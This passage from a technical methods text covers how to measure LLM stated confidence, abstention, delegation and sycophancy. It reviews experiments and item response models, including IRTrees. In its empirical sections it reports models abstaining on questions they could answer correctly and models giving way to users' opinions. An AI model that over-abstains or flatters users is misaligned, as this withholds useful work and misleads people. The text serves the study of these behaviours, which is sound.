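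Changing the wording of the confidence question can matter much more. Xia and colleagues asked nine models in seven ways how confident they were in the same answers. The versions used different numerical scales, different words such as "probability" and "certainty", and verbal categories from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". For one factual question, GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Of the five methods they compared for estimating confidence, stated confidence was the most sensitive to prompt wording. It varied more in the OLMo models than in larger ones such as GPT-4o.

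An average over many items is more stable. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro and found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. When they asked for confidence as a percentage instead of a decimal, the gap changed by less than 3 points for three models and grew by 9 for Phi-4-mini. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 points to 32, although the 32-point figure comes from only one version of the question prompt, compared with three for the 60-point figure. All five models remained clearly overconfident.

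Sometimes a model doesn't state its confidence in a readable form. With one version of the question prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in 0.2% of its responses on a sentiment test, compared with at least 94% with three other versions. Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude any combination of model, benchmark and prompt in which fewer than 80% of the confidence reports are readable, because the readable reports may differ from the rest.

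Filling in missing confidence reports can be worse than excluding them. In the first version of the atlas, the software recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it found no number, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The model's AUROC was 0.53 with those values included and 0.80 on the genuine reports alone, although the genuine reports may not be a representative sample.

The format in which models report confidence can also change which ones seem best at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Twenty models in the atlas had taken a separate test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUROC on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with their AUROC for stated confidence. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, yet its numerical confidence on MMLU separated right from wrong fairly well (AUROC 0.77). The two tests used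 different questions, which may account for part of the mismatch, but the mismatch is still a reason not to assume that Moran and Whiting's results for yes-or-no judgments apply to numerical confidence.

An evaluator can account for the wording of the confidence question by giving each version its own constant in the equation. If a wording raises every model's confidence by the same amount on the logit scale, it doesn't affect comparisons of κ between models. If it raises some models' confidence more than others', part of that effect will look like a difference in bias in a study that uses only one wording. Using several wordings and averaging each model's κ across them reduces this error.

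Karmakar and Chatterjee's figures give a rough idea of how much a second wording helps. Across their five models, overconfidence under the two wordings had a correlation of 0.67, which is very uncertain with so few models. If that is the reliability of one wording, averaging two would raise it to about 0.80. A true correlation of 0.50 between confidence bias and abstention would then appear as 0.41 on average with one wording and 0.45 with two, even if the evaluator measured abstention perfectly.

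## Testing whether confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability

An evaluator who has a success probability and a confidence report for every item can use a regression to test whether confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability. For abstention, the regression is

logit(Pr(abstain)) = α + γ · C + δ · logit(P)

Here C is the confidence report, on the logit scale if it is a probability. The coefficient γ is the change in the log-odds of abstaining when C rises by one unit and P stays the same. If abstention depends only on the chance of success, γ is zero. If γ is negative, the model abstains less on items where it reports more confidence than it usually does at that P. The constant α reflects how readily the model abstains overall. Matching items on P would test the same thing, but a regression can also use items that have no match.

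### One model, many items

The within-model version of the test has one row per item, so a single benchmark can provide thousands. All the evidence about γ comes from items where the model's confidence departs from its usual reporting line. If a model followed exactly the rule that A and B share, C would be a function of P, and no regression could separate their effects.

Those departures can be noise or private knowledge about the item. Private knowledge can make confidence predict abstention with fitted P held fixed, even if abstention depends only on the true chance of success. This matters less if models have little private knowledge, as Moran and Whiting found for yes-or-no reports. An evaluator can also avoid the problem by estimating P from repeated runs.

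### Many models, one row each

The between-model version has one row per model. The outcome is how readily the model abstains at a given P, the predictor is its confidence bias κ, and the control is its ability θ. Answering the question about the twenty models requires this version, but it has very little statistical power. With 20 models and one control, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.46 to reach p = 0.05. If the true partial correlation is 0.30, a test with 20 models will fail to detect it about three times in four, and 80% power would require about 86 independent models. If the 20 models provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the threshold rises to 0.67.

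Ability may confound this comparison less than expected. Across the 20 models that Moran and Whiting tested, average confidence correlated poorly with average accuracy, so ability explained little of the variation in how often the models said yes.

The relationship between confidence and abstention within models can differ from the relationship between models. Suppose model X states confidences spread evenly between 70% and 100% and abstains below 90%, while model Y states confidences spread evenly between 40% and 70% and abstains below 50%. Within each model, low confidence always leads to abstention. But X, the more confident model, abstains on two thirds of the items, while Y abstains on one third. Conversely, training might make a model report lower confidence and abstain more often on all questions alike. Confidence and abstention would then be correlated between models but not within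 any of them.

A single regression on all models' rows mixes the within-model and between-model effects of confidence. To estimate them separately, the analyst can enter each model's average confidence and its deviation from that average on each item as two predictors. The within-model effect shows whether low reported confidence on a question predicts that the model will abstain, and the between-model effect shows whether more confident models abstain less often.

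### An abstention experiment in four phases

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most thorough within-model test so far, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded two measures of confidence in it. One was a verbal rating in ten classes. The other, log-probability confidence, was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions.

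In the second phase, the models answered the questions again with a fifth option to abstain. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's internal activations, and in the fourth they told all four models how confident they had to be to answer. They also ran Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that abstain fairly often.

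It is important to measure confidence before giving the model the option to abstain. In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's abstentions had a correlation of −0.69 with its first-phase confidence and 0.63 with the threshold in the prompt. When confidence was taken from the fourth phase instead, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. The later confidence already reflected the instruction in the prompt, so it was more a record of the decision than a predictor of it.

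To control for difficulty, the researchers ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question, shuffling the options each time, and used the share of correct answers as the score, so a higher score means an easier question. When log-probability confidence was the only predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained, its coefficient was −4.87, and 10 more points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless predictor, was 0.106 for confidence alone and 0.019 for difficulty alone. With controls for difficulty, the question's topic and how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, the confidence coefficient was −5.26 and the difficulty coefficient was not significant.

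For the other three models, the study reports the difficulty coefficient with and without confidence.

| Model | Accuracy in phase 1 | Abstention in phase 2 | Difficulty coefficient, alone | Difficulty coefficient, with confidence | Confidence coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | −1.22 | −0.84 | −5.57 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | −1.06 | −0.48 | −5.46 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | −0.76 | 0.04 | −4.51 |

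When the regression included confidence, difficulty remained significant only for Gemma. The confidence coefficients are similar across models, but the models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. At 60% confidence and average difficulty, the fitted curves give abstention rates of 23% for Gemma, 58% for Qwen and 69% for DeepSeek.

The within-model and between-model patterns also run in opposite directions in these data. Each of the three models abstained less on easier questions. Between models, Gemma was the least accurate and abstained least, while DeepSeek was the most accurate and abstained most. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern. With one control, a partial correlation across four models would have to exceed 0.997 to be significant.

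### What verbal confidence adds

Verbal confidence was a poor guide to whether answers were right, but it predicted abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for log-probability confidence, difficulty and the other variables (all p < 10⁻⁶). In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, and the rest give the pseudo-R² for predicting abstention in the second phase.

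| Model | AUROC, verbal | AUROC, log-probability | Controls only | Controls and log-probability | Controls and verbal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

For Gemma, verbal confidence was barely better than chance at identifying right answers, yet it predicted abstention better than log-probability confidence did. To check whether poor calibration could explain the results, the researchers converted each verbal class to the accuracy observed for it on separate questions. Verbal confidence still added to the prediction in every model, but its contribution fell from 0.064 to 0.019 for Gemma and from 0.043 to 0.011 for DeepSeek, while it grew for GPT-4o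 and Qwen. The conversion merges classes when higher stated confidence doesn't come with higher accuracy, so much of verbal confidence's original contribution in Gemma and DeepSeek probably came from distinctions that had little to do with being right.

Neither kind of confidence fully accounts for abstention. Gemma's internal activations just before its first-phase answer predicted later abstention with a residual AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both. One component of these activations predicted correctness, but it added nothing to the prediction of abstention (0.51).

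### Changing the confidence or the rule

A regression can't show that confidence causes abstention, because something else may produce both. For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations. They computed the pattern by subtracting Gemma's average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, using only questions it had answered correctly. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained on about 28% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

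Gemma's ability seems to have changed little. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right, close to its 55.1% in the first phase, when it had to answer every question. The push towards low confidence made it abstain on two thirds of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 59.2%. The extra abstentions were therefore almost as common on questions it would have got right as on those it would have got wrong.

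It is less clear that the steering changed confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, in a prompt that offered both. The pattern may therefore represent the choice between answering and abstaining as much as a belief about being right. Their mediation analysis has the same problem. It attributes 67% of the steering effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers, but the model picks the most probable option, so this shift is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain. Kumaran's follow-up study used a direction specific to verbal confidence, derived from activations recorded before Gemma 4 saw any abstention prompt. Steering along it also changed abstention, which is better evidence that the state behind the verbal reports affects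 behaviour.

The fourth phase changed the decision rule without manipulating confidence. The prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, and to answer only if that likelihood exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Raising the threshold made all four models abstain more often, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they answered. A model that followed the instruction exactly would treat one point of confidence as worth one point of threshold. The fitted worth of one point of confidence was 1.80 points of threshold for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

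Each question appears up to eleven times, but the regression treats those rows as independent. Even if all eleven counted as a single observation, the standard errors would grow only by a factor of √11, or 3.3, and the z for confidence would still be at least 4.9 in every model. The choice of prompt is a more serious limitation. The original wording had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

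The result seems to conflict with *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, in which raising the penalty for wrong answers hardly changed abstention. But the models in that study had to work out the threshold from the penalty, and models may be able to apply a threshold they are given without being able to derive one. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. In that study, applying a simple rule afterwards to the models' stated confidence would have avoided large losses at high penalties.

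### What an item response model would add

Kumaran and colleagues control for difficulty with GPT-4o's pass rate instead of an item response model. They do this even in the regressions for the other three models. An item response model would estimate a separate P for each language model on each question, with a standard error. It would also put the models on one scale, so the analyst could compare how often Gemma and DeepSeek abstain when they have equal chances of success. Four models are too few to estimate 1,000 difficulties, so this would require answers to the same questions from many more models. For the within-model test alone, 20 shuffled runs of each model would work about as well.

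### Error in the control

The main threat to a regression of behaviour on confidence and ability is that the control, ability, is only an estimate. Westfall and Yarkoni's ice cream example showed that a noisy control leaves some confounding behind, and for this regression we can calculate how much.

Suppose that a behaviour Y, such as answering instead of abstaining, depends on true ability θ with a correlation of β, and that confidence C has no effect on it. Confidence still has a correlation of ρ with ability. The analyst has only an estimate of ability, θ̂, with reliability r. Reliability is the squared correlation between the estimate and the true value, so θ̂ has a correlation of √r with θ. If the error in θ̂ is unrelated to everything else, the three correlations the analyst observes are

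corr(C, Y) = βρ

corr(θ̂, Y) = β√r

corr(C, θ̂) = ρ√r

With two standardised predictors, the regression coefficient for confidence is

[corr(C, Y) − corr(θ̂, Y) · corr(C, θ̂)] / [1 − corr(C, θ̂)²]

Substituting the three correlations gives

βρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

This is zero only if the estimate is perfect (r = 1), confidence is unrelated to ability, or ability has no effect on the behaviour. With β = 0.6, ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, it is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.075. The table gives the result for other reliabilities, with the z statistic expected from 1,000 independent observations.

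| Reliability of the control | Spurious coefficient for confidence | z with 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 5.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 8.3 |

When reliability is 0.80, the analyst will usually conclude that confidence predicts behaviour beyond ability, even though it has no effect. Adding more items makes this false result more statistically significant, as in Westfall and Yarkoni's simulation.

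The same formula applies within one model if logit(P) replaces ability. A reliability of 0.80 is realistic in that case, because difficulties fitted to the answers of 20 models have a standard error of about 0.50, which gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 if the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1. Between models, a 100-item test measures ability with a reliability of about 0.95 when abilities have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.83 if the study includes only frontier models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. However, a between-model coefficient of 0.075 would have a standard error of about 0.23 with 20 models, so this bias mostly causes false findings in within-model tests.

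### How much this affects the abstention study

GPT-4o's pass rates are a good control for GPT-4o. Their reliability over 20 runs is about 0.94, estimated from their mean and spread. Confidence also fitted abstention far better than the pass rate did, which couldn't happen if abstention depended only on the chance of success that the pass rate measures. However, the pass rate averages over many orders of the options, while the model's confidence refers to one order. If that order made a question easier for GPT-4o, its confidence could reflect this but the pass rate would not.

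The control is much weaker for the other models. The researchers also computed Gemma's own pass rates, which correlated at only 0.44 with GPT-4o's. Allowing for noise in Gemma's 20 runs, GPT-4o's pass rate has a reliability of about 0.2 as a measure of Gemma's chance of success. As a check, the researchers used Gemma's own pass rates in the steering analysis, and the results barely changed. Also using them in the second-phase regression would show how much of Gemma's confidence coefficient comes from difficulty that GPT-4o's pass rates don't capture.

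The finding about verbal confidence is safer because verbal confidence was only weakly related to correctness. Any spurious effect depends on the correlation, ρ, between confidence and the chance of success. For GPT-4o and Gemma, the verbal AUROCs imply a ρ of roughly 0.1. Even if the chance of success fully determined abstention, a signal with that correlation could explain only about 1% of the variance. Adding verbal confidence to the controls raised the pseudo-R² by 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Gemma. A pseudo-R² is not exactly a share of variance, but these increases are too large for an imperfect control to explain.

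### Removing the error

An analyst who knows the reliability, r, can make a simple correction by dividing each correlation that involves estimated ability by √r. In the example with r = 0.8, the observed correlations are 0.30 between confidence and behaviour, 0.54 between estimated ability and behaviour, and 0.45 between confidence and estimated ability. Dividing the last two by 0.894 gives 0.60 and 0.50, and the coefficient for confidence becomes (0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / 0.75 = 0. The correction depends on having the right reliability. Assuming 0.9 would give a coefficient of 0.04, and assuming 0.7 would give −0.06, so it helps to report the result for a range of plausible reliabilities.

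Joint estimation avoids the separate correction by fitting the right-or-wrong marks, the confidence reports and the abstentions in one statistical model, with ability and difficulty as unknowns. The estimate of γ then automatically reflects uncertainty about P. But a mistake in one part of the model, such as the wrong curve for the confidence reports, can also distort the ability estimates.

Large school surveys often use a compromise called plausible values. The analyst draws several possible abilities for each respondent from the probability distribution of its ability given its answers, runs the regression once for each set of draws, and combines the results. The distribution must also take the respondent's confidence and behaviour into account. If it uses only the right-or-wrong marks, each draw is still a noisy measure of ability, and the spurious coefficient on confidence remains.

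None of these methods helps if the control measures the wrong thing, as GPT-4o's pass rate partly does for Gemma. An experiment that changes confidence while keeping the questions and the model the same doesn't depend on a control for ability. Kumaran and colleagues changed confidence through steering and the decision rule through thresholds, but they didn't use joint estimation, plausible values or a correction for reliability. Their strongest evidence that confidence affects abstention beyond ability therefore comes from these experiments, though there are doubts about what the steering changed.

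Changing who an answer is attributed to may be a gentler way to change confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented multiple-choice answers as coming either from the model or from the user. Stated confidences in the four options, asked about one at a time, should have added up to 100%. They added up to between about 198% and 315% when the answers were attributed to the model, and between 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user. An evaluator could change the attribution and then allow the model to abstain. If abstention changed with confidence, the answer's chance of being right couldn't be the reason, since the answer would be the same. However, a model might also be more reluctant to withdraw an answer simply because it is presented as its own.

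### Predicting correctness is a different test

Researchers often judge a confidence signal by how much it adds to other predictors of correctness. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B on three benchmarks of difficult questions. They compared verbal confidence with two other signals, which they call coverage and geometry. Coverage is how often a separate model's list of suggested answers included the right one, so it works as a measure of difficulty. Geometry converts successive passages of the model's reasoning into lists of numbers and measures how closely they approach one of the candidate answers.

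The median AUC for predicting correctness was 0.73 for coverage, 0.67 for geometry, 0.59 for verbal confidence and 0.78 for all three together. Two different models suggested the answers, which gave 18 combinations of benchmark, reasoning model and suggesting model. Coverage added information to the other two signals in all 18 combinations, geometry in 16 and verbal confidence in only 6. However, verbal confidence was the best single signal for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on medical questions, with an AUC of 0.76.

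Boubnovski Martell and colleagues did not test whether verbal confidence predicts what a model does, so their results don't settle whether it is worth collecting. Kumaran found that it can contribute much more to predicting behaviour than to predicting correctness. He tested four models without extended reasoning on two benchmarks and split the predictive power of three signals into shared and unique parts. Verbal measures uniquely accounted for a median of 2% of the explained variation in correctness. For abstention, the better verbal measure in each case accounted for a median of 34%.

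As he points out, this contrast could arise if the models simply abstain below a confidence threshold, because correctness is partly random and the decision to abstain is not. He therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that it shared with log-probability confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Log-probability confidence is an imperfect control, so the remainder might still contain some information about the chance of success, but if it contained much, it should have predicted correctness too. He concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, and he found the same dissociation in four reasoning models.

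A positive result in the regression is harder to interpret if a verbal report partly reflects how ready the model is to commit. The report and abstention may then be correlated at a fixed P because both measure the same disposition, rather than because a belief about accuracy guides the decision to abstain.

### Delegation, tool use and changed answers

Abstention is convenient to study because the model makes only one choice, but confidence could also affect other behaviours. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) studied delegation, the choice between answering alone and calling a tool for help. They let a model reason about a problem, then appended either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to its reasoning and let it continue. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so differences in ability or difficulty can't explain a difference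 in behaviour.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models on two sets of multi-step questions. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the models called the tool more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was between 53 and 70 points for two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, which the researchers accessed through commercial services.

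Saxena and Upadhyay count one of these changes as well targeted if the model ends up delegating a problem it had failed alone or answering one it had solved alone. A median of 42% of changes met this standard, only 2 points more than if the same number of changes had been made at random. A model that always obeys the sentence can't do better than random by this measure, but most of the nine models were far from always obeying. The experiment shows that confidence language can change delegation at a fixed ability. It doesn't show that a model's own confidence normally has this effect, because the researchers wrote the sentences.

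*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a small model's stated confidence to decide when the model should call a tool. A predictor based on the model's internal activations reached higher accuracy with fewer calls. The experiment tests whether confidence indicates when the model needs a tool, which is closer to predicting correctness than to predicting the model's choices.

Sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, is another behaviour that confidence might predict. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, and suggests that they are easier to sway when they lack confidence. But a wrong answer is also a sign of low P, and a model with low P may change its answer without any pressure. If it picks the right option in half of its runs, asking it again will often produce a different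 answer even if the user offers no opinion. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 still switched answers when its stated confidence was 98.9%, so high confidence does not guarantee resistance. To test the link, an evaluator would record confidence before applying any pressure, measure how often the model changes its answer when simply asked again, and regress the additional changes under pressure on confidence and P.

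## Estimating refusal, abstention and risk-taking alongside ability

Regressing abstention on the chance of success works only if abstention hasn't distorted the ability estimate. A model that abstains or refuses leaves gaps in its row of right and wrong answers, and its estimated ability θ depends on how the evaluator fills them.

### How abstentions distort ability

Suppose a model with ability θ = 1 is given Rasch items with difficulty b = 0. It would get 73% right if it answered them all, but it abstains on 30%. The evaluator can mark abstentions as wrong or drop them. The model may abstain at random, or mostly on items it would have got wrong. The table gives the estimated θ in each case.

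| The model's abstentions | θ if the evaluator marks them wrong | θ if the evaluator drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 80% would have been errors | 0.71 | 3.14 |

When the model abstains at random, it gets 51% of all the items right, so marking abstentions as wrong makes its estimated ability about equal to the items' difficulty. When it abstains selectively, it avoids 24 of its 27 expected errors per 100 items. It then gets 67 right out of the 70 it answers, so dropping the abstentions makes it look far more able than it is.

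Both errors occur in real data. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions with and without a third option, "Unknown". The models got 79% right without the third option. When they had it, they abstained on 35% of the questions and got 60% of all the questions right, or 91% of those they answered. If we ignore guessing, the log-odds of success estimate θ − b. The estimate is 1.34 when the models have to answer, 0.38 when abstentions count as wrong, and 2.29 when the evaluator drops abstentions.

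Marking abstentions wrong assumes that the model would have failed every item it skipped, and dropping them assumes that it would have done as well on those items as on the ones it answered. The model's true ability lies between the two estimates unless it would have done better on the skipped items. An evaluator who doesn't know how the model would have answered those items can therefore report both estimates as bounds.

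Dropping abstentions is harmless if they depend only on the item's difficulty, because the formula for P already includes difficulty, b. It is harmful when a model skips items on which its own chance of success is lower than the fitted P. A model can do this without much self-knowledge, for example by abstaining on questions about an obscure subject that happens to be harder for it than for the models used in calibration. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) warns more generally that estimates may be biased when missing responses are not random.

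Abstention rates can also vary with ability across models. *Modeling Skipped and Not‐Reached Items Using IRTrees* calls missing responses of this kind nonignorable, meaning that the analyst has to model them. Suppose a model with θ = −2 answers only ten items, all with b = −2, and gets five right. A standard normal prior pulls its ability estimate up to about −1.4. If weak models generally abstain more, dropping this model's many abstentions discards evidence that it is weak.

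*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats responses lost to safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as missing completely at random. This is doubtful for refusals, which depend on the request and on how strict the model is. The paper also simulates a harsher case in which every wrong answer to certain items is missing. In that case, the item response program mirt failed to return estimates. Such failures are expected because an item with only right answers left has no finite difficulty.

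Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a language model grader classed about 20% of replies as abstentions under one prompt. This total included 12.7% of replies in which the model declared the abstention in its first sentence and 7.7% in which it didn't. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for declarations counted 1%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals, reports how many there were for each model and condition, and repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the item's most common answer.

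### A forced pass and a free pass

The most direct solution is to give each model the same items twice, in separate sessions. In the forced pass, the prompt offers no way to abstain and tells the model to answer every item. The right-or-wrong marks from this pass go into the item response model, or the evaluator repeats the pass many times and uses the share of right answers as P. In the free pass, the model may abstain, and the evaluator records only whether it does. The analyst then fits

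logit(Pr(abstain)) = α + δ · logit(P)

which is the earlier regression without confidence. Here α is the log-odds of abstaining at an even chance of success, and a negative δ means that the model abstains less on items it is likely to get right.

α and δ also give a measure of risk-taking, the model's implied threshold for answering. This is the value of P at which the model abstains half the time, where logit(P) = −α / δ. With α = 0 and δ = −1, the threshold is 0.50. With α = −1.1 and δ = −1, it is 0.25, so the second model answers more often than not when its chance of being right is above 0.25. Two models of very different ability can have the same threshold.

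Kumaran and colleagues first required models to answer, then let them abstain. Ling and colleagues did the reverse. They took the true-or-false questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models then got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from a bias rather than from inability. But 66% is well below the 79% the models scored on all the questions, so they did tend to skip the harder ones. A cautious model could reasonably decline a question it has a 66% chance of getting right, depending on how bad an error would be.

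Moon's study tests how much the free pass depends on its wording. It covers four small open models, each saved at three stages of training (12 checkpoints in all), and several other open models. The free-pass prompt stated a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so answering has the higher expected score only when P is above t. A second version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At t = 0.75, this line raised average abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. The table gives the rates for some of the released models.

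| Model | Abstention with the scoring rule alone | Abstention with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 70% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 49% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 25% | 41% |
| Phi-4 | 16% | 40% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 10% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 4% | 76% |

The questions and the models are the same in both columns, so differences in ability can hardly explain the change. The added line also shortens replies, but asking only for brevity lowered abstention to 9%. The order of the models changes too. Granite abstains more than Tulu 3 under the scoring rule alone but much less with the added line. Across the 12 released models in Moon's results, the two columns have a rank correlation of only 0.15. An α from one wording therefore describes how the model responds to that wording, and the evaluator needs several wordings to estimate anything more general.

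The stated threshold had much less effect than the wording. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more, but it lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points under the scoring rule alone and by 0.8 points with the added line. Abstention was already at 93% with the added line, so it had little room to rise, but it had plenty of room under the rule alone.

Moon also tried to hold P, the believed chance of success, fixed by stating it. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer and a probability that the answer was correct, and the model chose whether to submit it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The measure is harsh, since a model with the right thresholds but a gradual response could score as low as 0.22, but 0.037 is well below even that. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3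 depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the design didn't hold P fixed for them.

The two passes may also produce different answers to the same question. If a model would have answered "Lisbon" in the free pass but answered "Porto" in the forced pass, the forced mark is weak evidence about the decision to abstain. In Moon's data, comparisons between abstention and the model's self-assessment changed noticeably depending on how such cases were treated. Repeating the forced pass reduces the problem because P then averages over the answers the model might give.

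Refusals of harmful requests are harder to study this way, since a model may keep refusing when told to answer. The evaluator can instead estimate ability from harmless questions on the same subject, although these may not require quite the same knowledge.

### Item response trees

When a forced pass isn't possible, the analyst can model the decision to answer as well as the answer. De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, treat an omitted answer as a third outcome alongside right and wrong. In their tree, the respondent first answers or omits the item, and any answer is then right or wrong. Kim, Deng and Wong explain in *Introduction to Item Response Tree (IRTree) Models* that each decision point in such a tree gets its own item response model.

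The analyst starts by splitting each item into two columns.

| Response | Answered? | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 0 | blank |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer | 1 | 1 |

The "Answered?" column has its own respondent trait η, the willingness to answer, and its own item parameter h, which is higher for items that invite an answer. The "Right?" column has the usual θ and b. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

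Pr(abstain) = 1 − σ(η + h)

Pr(wrong) = σ(η + h) · (1 − σ(θ − b))

Pr(right) = σ(η + h) · σ(θ − b)

A model with η = 0.85 and θ = 1 has a 0.70 chance of answering an item with h = 0 and b = 0. Its chance of giving a right answer is 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.51, its chance of giving a wrong one is 0.19, and its chance of abstaining is 0.30.

De Boeck and Partchev fit both columns together and assume that η and θ are jointly normal across respondents, with a correlation estimated from the data. If abler models answer more items, abstaining often will lower a model's estimated ability. The estimate for the weak model that answered only ten items would then be pulled less towards the average. The correlation is also of interest in itself, but with 20 independent models an estimate has to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero.

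*A Problem that Shouldn't be Skipped* (2025) applied this kind of tree to people learning online. It found that skipping a problem reflects meaningful differences between learners, and argued that single-trait models can bias ability estimates.

However, the tree assumes that, given η, θ and the item parameters, whether a model answers is independent of whether its answer would have been right. It therefore corrects for weak models abstaining more often, but not for a model that abstains on the particular items it would fail. In the invented case of selective abstention, the "Right?" column still contains 67 successes out of 70, so the estimated ability will stay close to 3.1 unless the correlation with η lowers it.

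An evaluator who has results from both passes can remove this weakness by taking every mark in the "Right?" column from the forced pass, so that items on which the model abstained are no longer blank. The evaluator can also test the tree's assumption directly by checking whether models abstain more often on items they failed in the forced pass than on other items with the same fitted P.

Trees can have more branches, with separate ones for refusals on safety grounds and admissions of ignorance, each with its own trait. Both leave the question unanswered, but a strict model may refuse often but rarely say that it doesn't know. *Modeling Skipped and Not‐Reached Items Using IRTrees* similarly separates questions that people skip from questions they don't reach. For language models, the closest equivalent to a question not reached is a reply that hits the output limit.

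De Boeck and Partchev's software couldn't estimate discriminations, so all items in a column had equally steep curves. The *pretree vignette* describes an updated version that allows more flexible trees. With few models in the table, equal steepness may still be the safer choice.

### When more of a disposition is not better

In an item response model, higher ability always raises the chance of success, but more willingness to abstain can raise or lower it, depending on the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) covers both cases by giving each question about Arctic science in two versions. One includes the right answer among the options, so abstaining is a mistake. The other replaces the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining is the best choice. A model that always abstains or never abstains therefore fails every question in one of the two versions.

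Many dispositions have a useful middle range. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A very cautious model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

To describe such items, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each one a band of dispositions in which success is likely. If φ is the model's position on the disposition scale, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, the chance of success is

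P = A · σ(a′(φ − l)) · σ(a′(u − φ))

One factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the disposition, and the other when it has too much. In the gambling example, where higher φ means more aversion to risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic discrimination of 1, P is 1.00 at φ = −1, the middle of the band, and falls to 0.90 at φ = 0, 0.54 at φ = 1 and 0.17 at φ = 2.

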